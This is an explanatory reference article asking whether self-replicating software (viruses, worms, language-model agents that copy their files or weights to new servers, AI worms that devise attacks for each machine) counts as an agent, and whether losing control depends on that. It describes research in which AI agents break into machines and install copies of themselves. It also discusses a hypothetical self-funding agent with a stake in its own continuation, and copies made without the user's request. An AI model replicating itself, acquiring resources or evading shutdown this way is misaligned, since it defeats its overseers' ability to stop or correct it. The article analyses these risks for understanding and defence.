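# Self-replicating software: whether it counts as an agent or as intelligent, and whether losing control of it depends on that

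## What self-replicating software is, and the two questions it raises

Self-replicating software is any program that makes working copies of itself that can make further copies. Computer viruses and worms are the familiar kinds. Researchers have evolved others inside simulated computers, and since 2025 several groups have built systems around language models, the technology behind chatbots, that can install themselves on new machines. One worm that disrupted networks around the world was 376 bytes long, about as much text as a short paragraph, while a system that copies its language model too may have to move more than a hundred gigabytes.

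Self-replicating software raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a program that spreads by itself counts as an agent or has any goals or intelligence. The second is whether people can lose control of a program only if it is an agent. The answers to both depend on exactly what gets copied and what the copies need to run.

### A machine that carries its own description

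The theory of self-replication is older than self-replicating software. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. A machine tool seems to need a complete plan of whatever it makes, plus the apparatus to carry out the plan, so it should always be more complicated than its product. If that were true everywhere, each machine in a line of machines building machines would be simpler than the one before. Organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and von Neumann wanted a design that could do the same and was exact enough to reason about.

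His design has three units and a tape. A building unit reads an encoded description of any machine and constructs that machine, a copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two, as *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains. Call the units A, B and C, and write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. Given φ(X), the three together turn out X with a copy of φ(X) attached. X can be any machine at all, so it can be A + B + C itself, and then

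(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

makes another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

According to lecture notes from Binghamton University, the copying unit makes three copies of the description, using up the original. The building unit uses up one copy in making the new machine, the new machine receives another, and the parent keeps the last so that it can start again. The design is not circular, because a designer can specify A and B completely before choosing which description to put on the tape. None of the three units can reproduce by itself.

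The machine therefore both follows its description as a set of instructions and copies it without interpreting it. This takes almost no extra work on a computer, because a program file is already such a description. The processor can execute it, and any copying command can duplicate it.

Von Neumann then added a component, D, that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to D's description on the tape produces offspring with an altered D, which they pass on, whereas a random change to the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. He thought the definition of self-reproduction should include this kind of heritable change, because otherwise a growing crystal would qualify.

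### Viruses and worms

The computer scientist Fred Cohen brought the idea into computer security. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen writes that he conceived his first virus on 3 November 1983 as an experiment for a weekly seminar. Hobbyists had written similar programs for the Apple II a few years earlier but did not call them viruses. Cohen's fuller paper, *Computer Viruses* (1987), calls a program a virus if it can alter other programs so that they contain a copy of it, and allows the copy to differ from the original.

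Cohen's example virus, which fits on half a page, looks for an executable file that does not begin with the marker 1234567 and attaches itself to the front of that file. If a trigger condition holds, it does damage. It then runs the original program, so the user notices only a slight delay. When a second user runs the infected file, the virus can reach everything that user has permission to change. Cohen's definition does not require a virus to be harmful, and he also sketched one that asks permission and compresses the files it infects to save disk space.

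*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes worms as programs that run independently of a host program and travel from machine to machine over network connections without changing other programs. The first worms, which John Shoch and Jon Hupp described at Xerox in 1982, did useful chores such as delivering mail and reclaiming file space. A fixed-code worm is one whose author wrote all its ways of spreading in advance, as was true of every worm before language models.

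Spafford complained that Cohen's formal definition was too broad because it included compilers, editors and ordinary file-transfer programs. The complaint is fair. Copying alone is a poor criterion, because a file-transfer program can copy itself, but only when someone tells it to.

### Language models, weights, harnesses and AI agents

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware, usually graphics processors (GPUs), can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and answer queries over the internet.

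A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that acts on that text. It picks a command out of the model's output, runs it, feeds back the result and keeps notes so that work can continue over many steps. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a typical harness in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. On each pass, the model describes the current state, lists what is still missing, records what it has learned and plans three steps ahead. The harness then runs the next command and returns the output.

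Engineers call the whole arrangement an AI agent. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from the environment. This label for a kind of software leaves open whether the loop is an agent in the philosophical sense.

### What each kind copies and what it depends on

A fixed-code worm copies only its own program. Everything else it needs, most importantly a computer with the right flaw, must already be there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "encoded logic". The attack fails if the target differs from what the worm's author assumed, and patching a finite list of flaws is enough to stop the spread.

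An agent-file replicator copies a few text files. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* works through the example of OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026. Anyone can download the harness for free, so OpenClaw agents differ only in a set of files of about 50 kilobytes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a default template that points the agent to one file for its character and another for the person it helps. Because the agent remembers nothing from previous sessions, the template also points it to daily notes and a long-term memory file.

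In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a virtual server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the new instance. The upload takes about a second. The copy sends every query to a language model hosted by a company rather than running its own. It also needs a server and, eventually, money.

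An AI worm uses a language model to work out how to spread to each new machine, and can also copy the model's weights to it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents transferred the weights, harness and prompt to a machine they had broken into. The largest model's weights were about 119 gigabytes. Once the transfer is complete, such a copy needs no outside service, but it needs a machine with suitable GPUs, which few servers on the internet have. The worm that Guan and colleagues built partly avoids this problem by running the model on captured machines that have a GPU, while copies on weaker machines send their queries to those.

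Some researchers would not call the agent-file case self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the weights. Pan and colleagues require a separate copy that survives without the original. They tested mainly open-weight models because an agent and its replica both stop if a company shuts down the server that hosts their model.

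An agent-file replicator does depend on a model provider, but that is a weak reason not to count it as self-replicating, because every replicator depends on its surroundings. Von Neumann's machine floated in an unlimited supply of spare parts, and a virus can't replicate without programs to infect. Who controls the supply matters more. A model provider can cut off an agent-file replicator by blocking its queries, at least until the agent switches to another provider, but nobody can remove all the world's vulnerable computers with one decision.

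What counts as a copy is also less obvious than it seems. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that one model can support many personas, and that an agent may keep its individual history when its underlying model changes. Two instances of BobClaw running on different models would share files and memories but might behave quite differently. In Air and colleagues' tests of commercial models, the agents could not access the models' weights and installed an open-weight model instead, so they spread something other than themselves.

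### Five test cases

Five cases between them strain most definitions of agency and intelligence:

- Slammer, also known as Sapphire, was a fixed-code worm of 2003 that sent itself to random internet addresses, carried no malicious payload and infected at least 75,000 machines, by the count of Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*.
- Tierra is a simulated computer in which Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, let an 80-instruction program copy itself with occasional random errors, so that its descendants evolved.
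- PlugX is a family of malware with a variant that spreads on USB drives, and Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, took over the one address it reported to and found hundreds of thousands of internet addresses still calling in.
- An agent-file replicator is an agent like BobClaw, which spreads by copying its text files and rents or borrows everything else.
- The AI worm of Guan and colleagues, which they ran only on an isolated network, devises an attack for each machine it meets and runs its own copy of an open-weight model on the GPUs it captures.

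Calling PlugX a "worm" is a little loose, because it spreads through USB drives rather than over a network, but the researchers who studied it use the word.

### Replication, variation, autonomy and propensity

These cases differ in several ways that the word "self-replicating" hides. Replication only means making working copies. Variation also requires that the copies differ and pass on their differences. Ray held that viruses and worms replicate but do not evolve, because ordinary machine code is so brittle that almost any random change produces a program that does not run. A flipped bit in an unused part of a worm's code would be inherited just as a change in von Neumann's D would be, but changes to a worm lack a reasonable chance of being useful. Tierra's instruction set was designed to give its programs that chance. An agent's text files have it too, because an agent can add a sentence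 to its own instructions and still function.

Autonomy here means how little human help each round of copying needs. Slammer needed none after its release. Cohen's compression virus needs the user's approval every time. BobClaw needs one instruction and then handles the details without help. Autonomy in this limited sense only means not needing help, so even a falling row of dominoes has it.

The last distinction is between capability and propensity, which Air and colleagues define as whether a system can replicate if it tries and whether it seeks to. Their experiments measured only capability, since the prompt told the agent to break into the target and set up a copy. The distinction doesn't matter for Slammer, because its code can only spread and does so whenever it runs. A language model can do many other things, and it may refuse a task it is able to do. One model that succeeded in some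 of these runs refused the opening task in 77 of 124. A successful test therefore shows that a system can copy itself when a person asks it to.

### Why agency and control are separate questions

Loss of control is a state in which nobody can reliably steer, correct or stop a system. This definition does not require the system to have goals or intelligence. Calling something an agent describes where its behaviour comes from but does not settle whether anyone can stop it, just as an employee is an agent whose employer can still dismiss her.

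If anything on the list above is an agent, BobClaw is, and Alice can stop it by deleting two servers. The Internet Worm of November 1988 was a fixed-code program with no model of anything, yet it "spread out of control", in Spafford's words, across thousands of machines. Tierra's programs are on most views neither agents nor a danger. Ray worried that evolving machine code on real computers would be difficult to eradicate, so he confined the programs to a simulated computer, where the real computer treats them only as data. The remaining combination, an agent outside human control, would be the same OpenClaw files on a host that no human runs, paid for with money the agent earned.

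Under a broad definition of agency, the 1988 worm may be an agent. Even then, people can lose control of something that isn't an agent, though the example has to come from outside software. A wildfire can be beyond anyone's control, and hardly anybody thinks it is trying to burn the forest.

Whether a program is under control also depends on who is trying to control it and when. PlugX's original operators could no longer use it, but Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who took over its server could send commands to the infected machines.

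Agency may still make self-replicating software harder to control. Guan and colleagues argue that patching a single flaw does not protect against their worm, because it can revise its approach when an attack fails. That ability is close to what many writers mean by pursuing a goal. Slammer, a worm without that ability, still reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before any human operator could have responded.

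## Agency: which definitions a worm meets

Whether Slammer or BobClaw is an agent depends on the definition, and computer scientists, biologists and philosophers define the term very differently. One of the loosest definitions is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that if taking input counts as perceiving and giving output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. On that reading, the definition covers every worm, but also a pocket calculator.

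### Sensing, acting and having an agenda

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails this definition because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. A thermostat meets the definition, which they accept because definitions can give strange results in extreme cases.

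Their taxonomy divides agents into biological, robotic and computational agents, and divides computational agents into software agents and artificial life. It lists computer viruses as one of three classes of software agent, alongside task-specific agents and entertainment agents. But they never test a virus against their own definition, and whether a virus meets it is less clear than the taxonomy suggests.

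Slammer fails the same test as the payroll program, because nothing it does can affect what it senses later. Once running, it reads the machine's clock to seed a random number generator, then sends out copies in an endless loop without sensing anything more or waiting for a reply. Cohen's example virus looks for files that lack its marker, so each infection does change what it will find next time. Its problem is that it runs only when somebody opens an infected program, and then it stops.

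PlugX fits the definition better because it runs continuously, detects the USB drives it copies itself to and reads its server's replies. Tierra's programs also qualify if a simulated computer counts as an environment, as it does for Franklin and Graesser. Each copy a program writes takes up some of the memory where it must find space for the next one.

Franklin and Graesser use the phrase "its own agenda" loosely. An agenda can consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals that another agent designed in, as in software. A worm's agenda is whatever its author wrote it to do, so the requirement excludes very little. A stricter reading, on which the agenda must not come from anyone else, would exclude the thermostat and the worms, but also BobClaw, which copies itself because Alice told it to.

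They add that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. By much the same reasoning, BobClaw's files are not an agent on a server with no access to a language model.

### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, describe a weak notion of agency, which they consider fairly uncontroversial, and a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense has four properties:

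- autonomy: it works "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and perhaps with people, through some kind of agent-communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in good time;
- pro-activeness: besides responding, it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

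Slammer shows initiative but doesn't respond to its environment, since it starts sending without any prompt and ignores whatever happens next. Tierra's programs lack social ability because they exchange no messages. PlugX exchanges commands and replies with a server, but whether that counts as an agent-communication language is a matter of judgment. BobClaw has all four properties, since it writes to Alice in English, reads the result of each command and completes the copying while she sleeps. The AI worm of Guan and colleagues probably has all four too, since its copies exchange queries and answers.

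Social ability seems out of place on this list, since a hermit is an agent. Without that requirement, Tierra's programs would nearly qualify, but Slammer would still fail because it isn't reactive. Wooldridge and Jennings treat mobility, the ability to move around a network, as an optional property of agents, so on their account spreading from machine to machine is not evidence of agency.

The strong notion also requires that people conceive of the system, or build it, in terms they normally keep for humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Conceiving of a system this way is easy. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example that describes a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description fits, but it is useless because we already understand the switch. Talk of Slammer's beliefs would likewise help nobody predict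 what it does, because analysts have read all of its code.

BobClaw meets the strong notion of agency almost automatically, because the files that define it describe it in human terms. Those terms reflect how people built it, so whether it believes anything remains open. The discussion of goal-directedness covers when it is right to explain a system by its beliefs and goals.

### Agency at a chosen level of description

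In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose three criteria for agency, meant to include agents that can do good or harm without having minds. Interactivity is responding to a stimulus by changing state, autonomy is changing state without a stimulus, and adaptability is changing the "transition rules" that govern those changes. Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the choice of what to observe about it.

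Whether Donald Michie's Menace, a machine from around 1961, counts as an agent depends on what an observer can see. Menace plays noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, each of which stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random, makes that move and, after the game, takes out the beads that led to a loss or adds more of those that led to a win. An observer who watches one game sees no learning. Over a few hundred games, the observer sees Menace change the way it plays, which makes it adaptable and therefore an agent. If the observer can also look inside the boxes, they see one fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

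Whether the AI worm counts as adaptable also depends on how the observer describes it. A defender who watches one attack fail and a different one follow sees the worm change how it works. An engineer with access to the weights sees that they stay the same and only the text they process changes. BobClaw clearly seems to change its own rules when it rewrites its instructions, but the engineer can treat those files as part of its state too. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that no program is adaptable, and perhaps no brain is either.

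The definition therefore can't settle whether a worm is an agent until someone justifies a choice of level. A person trying to stop a worm has good reason to observe what it does on the network and ignore its weights, because reading billions of numbers doesn't reveal which attack comes next. Slammer doesn't meet the definition at either level. It has autonomy in this sense, because it steps through the states of its random number generator unprompted, but it responds to nothing and its rule never changes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents (2008)* uses the same levels to argue that a program whose table of rules nobody can modify is not a moral agent when seen with the designer's knowledge, and that its designer keeps full responsibility for it.

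In Tierra, the answer depends on whether one counts a single program or its lineage. A single program does not revise its rules in response to anything. Random errors change the rules, and over many generations the lineage comes to behave quite differently.

### Whose norms does a worm follow?

All the accounts so far allow someone else to supply the agent's purpose. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, do not. They set three conditions, each necessary:

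- individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary for it;
- interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and adjusts its own exchanges with the environment;
- normativity: it makes those adjustments according to a norm that it generates, by which it can succeed or fail.

Their examples show what each condition excludes. Gas in a container has no individuality, because the container sets its limits. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the cat is the one acting. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but serve no norm, so they are not actions. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

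The full definition explains where the norm comes from. A system is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network also needs certain things from its environment. It is an agent if it alters its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. Because the network would otherwise fall apart, there is something it must do and can fail to do. According to Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), agents differ from ordinary physical systems in that norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria.

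An individual worm is not precarious in this way. A copy of PlugX on a USB stick in a drawer does nothing and may last for years. A population can be precarious, as Slammer's was. Slammer existed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, and the outbreak could continue only while copies infected machines faster than people cleared them. But a running copy needed nothing from the others and did not change its behaviour when they disappeared. The AI worm comes closer to a network of mutual support, because copies on weak machines rely on the captured GPUs and can help capture more.

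We can test whether a worm that keeps copying itself has a norm of its own, or only its author's, by looking at cases where the two would differ. Suppose an author writes a worm that deletes itself on a certain date. The deletion is a success by the author's standard but a failure by any standard based on the worm's survival, and the worm deletes itself anyway. Similarly, flaws in Slammer's random number generator kept individual copies from ever trying large parts of the internet. We call this a bug because of what the author evidently wanted, but it made no difference to the copies.

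An agent can adopt a norm from outside as its own. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for social norms, which people adopt from others, but they expect success or failure to affect whoever follows the norm in some way. Success or failure has no such effect on Slammer. They also say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. This counts against the AI worm being an agent, because its makers built it to spread.

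The best candidate would be a version of BobClaw that pays for its own server and model queries with money it earns. It would have to act to keep running, and a week of bad work would put that at risk. The definition does not require life, so it does not exclude such a system in principle. One objection is that Barandiaran and colleagues want the regulation to come from the system as a whole, not from one part that controls the rest, and a single language model makes nearly all of BobClaw's decisions.

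### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The standard philosophical theory defines an agent as something that can act intentionally, and explains intentional action by mental states. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the example of a person reaching for a cup. The movement is an action because the person wants coffee and believes the cup contains some, and this desire and belief cause the movement.

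Slammer, PlugX and Tierra's programs contain nothing that plausibly counts as a belief. Language-model systems such as BobClaw are harder to classify. Before BobClaw copies itself, it may write that it needs a server, that the server needs OpenClaw and that it will install OpenClaw next. If the harness feeds that text back to the model, the plan helps cause the commands that follow, and a different plan would usually lead to different commands. A philosopher who identifies mental states by what they do may count such a plan as an intention.

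Others will deny that BobClaw has beliefs. John Searle imagined an English speaker who follows written instructions and produces correct Chinese sentences without understanding any of them. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) recounts his conclusion that manipulating symbols is not understanding and that only something with the same causal powers as a brain could think. If he is right, BobClaw's plan is not about servers, even if it reliably leads to one. The disagreement is about what beliefs are, so watching BobClaw for longer will not settle it.

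Some philosophers require less for agency than the standard theory does. They point to people who act without prior intention, as when someone catches a falling object by reflex. Harry Frankfurt and others distinguish a higher kind of agency, which requires attitudes towards one's own attitudes, such as disapproving of one's habit of eating when anxious. BobClaw's ability to edit the file that describes its character resembles this, but an edit changes its behaviour only to the extent that the model follows it.

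### Agency by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require mental states like ours, and they replace the yes-or-no question with four scales. They describe AI agents as systems able to perform "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action" in several domains with limited outside control. Each scale runs from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy (A) is the ability to act without direction, from complete dependence on a principal, the person or group the system acts for, to working with no oversight at all.
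- Efficacy (E) combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, from simulations to the physical world.
- Goal complexity (GC) starts with no goal, passes through a single goal pursued directly and goals broken into subgoals, and ends with a system that generates its own goals.
- Generality (G) is breadth, from one specific task to everything human minds can do.

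Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1. A Waymo self-driving car scores higher on every axis (A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2), but lower on generality than ChatGPT-3.5, an ordinary chatbot, which gets G.3. The table below compares Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, with this report's own scores for two worms.

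| Axis | Slammer | AI worm | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.1 or A.5 | A.4 in the laboratory, A.5 if released | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.3 | E.2 in the laboratory, at least E.3 if released | E.3 |
| Goal complexity | GC.1 at most | GC.3 or GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 | G.3 |

Slammer's autonomy score is the strangest because the worm fits two levels of the scale. It exactly matches A.1, where a system performs a single automated task, but it also matches A.5, where a system performs all its tasks without oversight or control. The scale is based on the assumption that a system which escapes supervision will also be able to do many things.

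Russell and Norvig, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. Slammer relies entirely on its designer's knowledge, so by that standard it has no autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) instead treats autonomy as having several dimensions, including self-direction and self-sufficiency. Slammer is highly self-sufficient but has no self-direction. The AI worm has a good deal of both, because it works out how to attack a machine that its makers did not describe to it.

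The efficacy scores involve some guesswork. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments that a system affects through people, and physical ones. A worm on the internet fits none of these neatly, since it changes real computers without anyone's help. Slammer's E.3 is for the whole outbreak, and a single copy would score lower. The AI worm's isolated test network is closest to a simulation. The AI worm scores low on generality because its harness uses the language model for only one family of tasks, though the model can do others, such as writing poetry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

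The worms differ most in goal complexity. Slammer repeats one step, whereas the AI worm has to examine a machine, choose a weakness, exploit it, install itself, and revise the plan when a step fails. If Slammer has no goal at all, its score drops to GC.0. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an entity without a goal is not an agent, so their scales still include one yes-or-no requirement.

### The objection that agency has no scale

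Timaite and Castelle reject the idea that agency is a property that a system has more or less of. They argue that people attribute agency to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", and they cite a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot took it for an agent while others did not. They also suspect that companies want to persuade the public that their products are agents so that people will blame the products for what the companies did.

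*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities of agents: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system can have much of one capacity and little of another, so agents do not fall on a single scale. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room. Both differ from a grain of sand carried by a current, even if all three trace the same path.

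This answers Ahearn's complaint about turning agency into a quantity, but not the claim that agency exists only in people's attributions. The facts behind a profile don't depend on attribution. The AI worm tries a new attack after a failure whether or not anybody is watching, and Slammer doesn't. If sociologists prefer to reserve the word "agency" for a social status, these differences will need another name, but they will matter just as much to a defender. The warning about blame is sound on either view, because Slammer had an author who is no less responsible if the worm is called an agent.

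### One copy, the population, the model or the author

So far "the worm" has sometimes meant a single copy and sometimes an outbreak. Franklin and Graesser noticed the same kind of ambiguity in Sumpy, a file-maintenance program with parts that move through the file system, compress files, make backups and put Sumpy to sleep. There need not be one correct unit to call the agent, because each part senses, acts and has a simple agenda, which makes it an agent, and Sumpy as a whole is an agent too.

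They are stricter about loose groups. When several scheduling programs arrange a meeting and then disperse, the group does not last long enough to be an agent. A Slammer outbreak lasts longer, but its copies share no information and do not coordinate, so calling the outbreak an agent adds little to calling it many copies. The AI worm's population has a better claim to being an agent, because some copies do the reasoning for others. If defenders clean one machine that has a GPU, they may disable several copies elsewhere.

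The model by itself is a poor candidate for an agent, because it runs when a query arrives and then stops, much like the payroll program. The harness gives it continuity and the means to act. BobClaw's hosted model may also be answering thousands of strangers who have nothing to do with copying BobClaw. The agent, if there is one, is the combination of files, harness and model. When Alice switches to another model, it is unclear whether BobClaw is still the same agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and recommend reassessing a system whenever its deployment changes. That is sensible for safety, but it doesn't settle the question for BobClaw.

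The human author remains an agent on every definition. In Donald Davidson's version of the standard theory, a person is the agent of whatever they bring about by acting intentionally, including unwanted results. The person who released the Internet Worm of 1988 is therefore the agent of the disruption, even if the worm spread further than planned. Franklin and Graesser mention a second everyday sense of the word, in which an agent is someone who acts in another's place with permission. PlugX acted for its operators in roughly that way, and now acts for whoever controls the address it reports to.

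BobClaw's first copy is easy to trace to Alice. Whether the software is also an agent matters most if that copy then makes another one that she never asked for. She started the process, but on the standard theory she did not intend this step, and it may have depended on a decision the copy made from its own notes.

### The definitions applied to the five cases

This table gives this reference's own verdicts on whether a worm meets each definition. Unless otherwise noted, each verdict applies to a single running copy together with the software it needs to run.

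| Definition | Slammer | Tierra program | PlugX | Agent-file replicator | AI worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | No | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Floridi and Sanders, observed from outside | No | No, but the lineage may | No | Yes | Yes |
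| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Beliefs, desires and intentions | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Slammer's failure to meet Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent is open to dispute, if only because they list viruses as agents. A defender of their taxonomy could treat the whole outbreak as the agent, rather than each copy, or say that a worm senses a vulnerable machine by succeeding in infecting it. The second argument is a stretch, because the copy that sent the packet receives no signal that the infection succeeded.

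The conclusion that PlugX does not meet Floridi and Sanders's definition assumes that its operators are outside the system. Their commands can change what PlugX does, so a system that includes them has plenty of adaptability, though nearly all of it comes from the operators.

The negative answers under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition are firm for Slammer and PlugX but less certain for the others. No author chose how Tierra's descendants copy themselves, and a self-funding agent-file replicator would have a real stake in its own continuation. Two entries in the last row are disputed because philosophers disagree about whether a written plan that guides behaviour is an intention or only functions as one.

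## Goal-directedness: whether a worm aims at spreading

A worm behaves as if it wanted to spread. Anyone watching Slammer in 2003 could have predicted its next move by assuming that it was trying to infect as many machines as possible, or equally well by knowing that it repeated one short loop. Behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on its outcome, so that it would change if it stopped producing that outcome. Slammer spread by sending out copies of itself, but it is harder to say whether the sending depended on that result. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results for worms.

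### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested judging a system by which way of predicting its behavior works best. On the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. On the design stance, we predict that it will do what its designer built it to do, as with an alarm clock. On the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that we are justified in saying a system has goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

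*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance, which explains behavior by beliefs and goals, suits a game-playing computer. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves is a huge list of numbers from which a reader can learn almost nothing, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

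Slammer is closer to the stone than the thermostat is, because its loop is as simple to describe as the goal of spreading and lets us predict more. From the loop, we can predict that Slammer will keep sending copies to machines that already have one and to addresses where there is no machine, which a program trying to spread would have reason to avoid. The AI worm is more like AlphaGo. We can't read its next command from its weights, but if we suppose that it is trying to get into a particular machine, we can predict that it will look for another way in after a failed login.

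*Personality Self-Replicators* takes this view of agents like BobClaw, which it says "want things in the behaviorist sense". The essay calls their aims "quasi-goals" to set aside whether a language model can really have a goal.

### Weighing an agent against a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They define a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the quantity it tries to maximise. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

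P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each hypothesis averages over either many rules or many goals. This matters because any behaviour has some rule that fits it perfectly after the fact. Averaging penalises a hypothesis for allowing behaviour that did not happen.

The method was tested on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacted only to its last move and the square in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it was heading for one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles, the result strongly favoured the device hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. The agent hypothesis was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a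 balloon 36 steps away, because a device was unlikely to reach such a remote spot by accident, even by a clumsy route. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although one could say that it wanted to avoid walls.

As an invented example of the calculation for a worm, suppose an investigator puts a program in ten altered situations, for instance by closing the flaw it exploits, and records whether its behaviour changes. Suppose also that the trials are independent, and that the probability of unchanged behaviour in each is 0.95 under the device hypothesis and 0.2 under the agent hypothesis.

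| Result | Likelihood if a device | Likelihood if an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes course | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001 | 5.8 million to 1 for device |
| Changes course eight times | 0.05⁸ × 0.95² ≈ 0.000000000035 | 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 | 190 million to 1 for agent |

The odds favour the device by 13 to 1 with three changes and the agent by about 6 to 1 with four. When results are as lopsided as those in the table, the observer's starting opinion hardly matters. Someone who initially thought an agent a thousand times less likely than a device would still end up at 190,000 to 1 for an agent in the second case.

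The example is too crude in two ways. First, it counts any change of course as evidence of a goal, so a program that changed course at random would seem to have one. A proper agent hypothesis has to predict which change will come. Orseau and colleagues' hypothesis does, which is why their method classified a randomly moving triangle as a device with probability 0.92. Second, the example's device hypothesis is too narrow. A fixed-code worm might carry a list of three attacks and move on to the second when the first fails. The simple device rule "try the next attack on the list" predicts that switch exactly. The investigator would have to close all three flaws to tell this worm from one that can devise a fourth attack.

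### Would the worm change if its actions had different effects?

A method that looks only at what a system does can mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it "functional agency" because it concerns how a system works, not whether it has experiences.

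Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to find out, it starts going left, because its rule for choosing depends on where the cheese tends to be.

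A worm's case has the same shape:

attack sent → machine captured → new copy running

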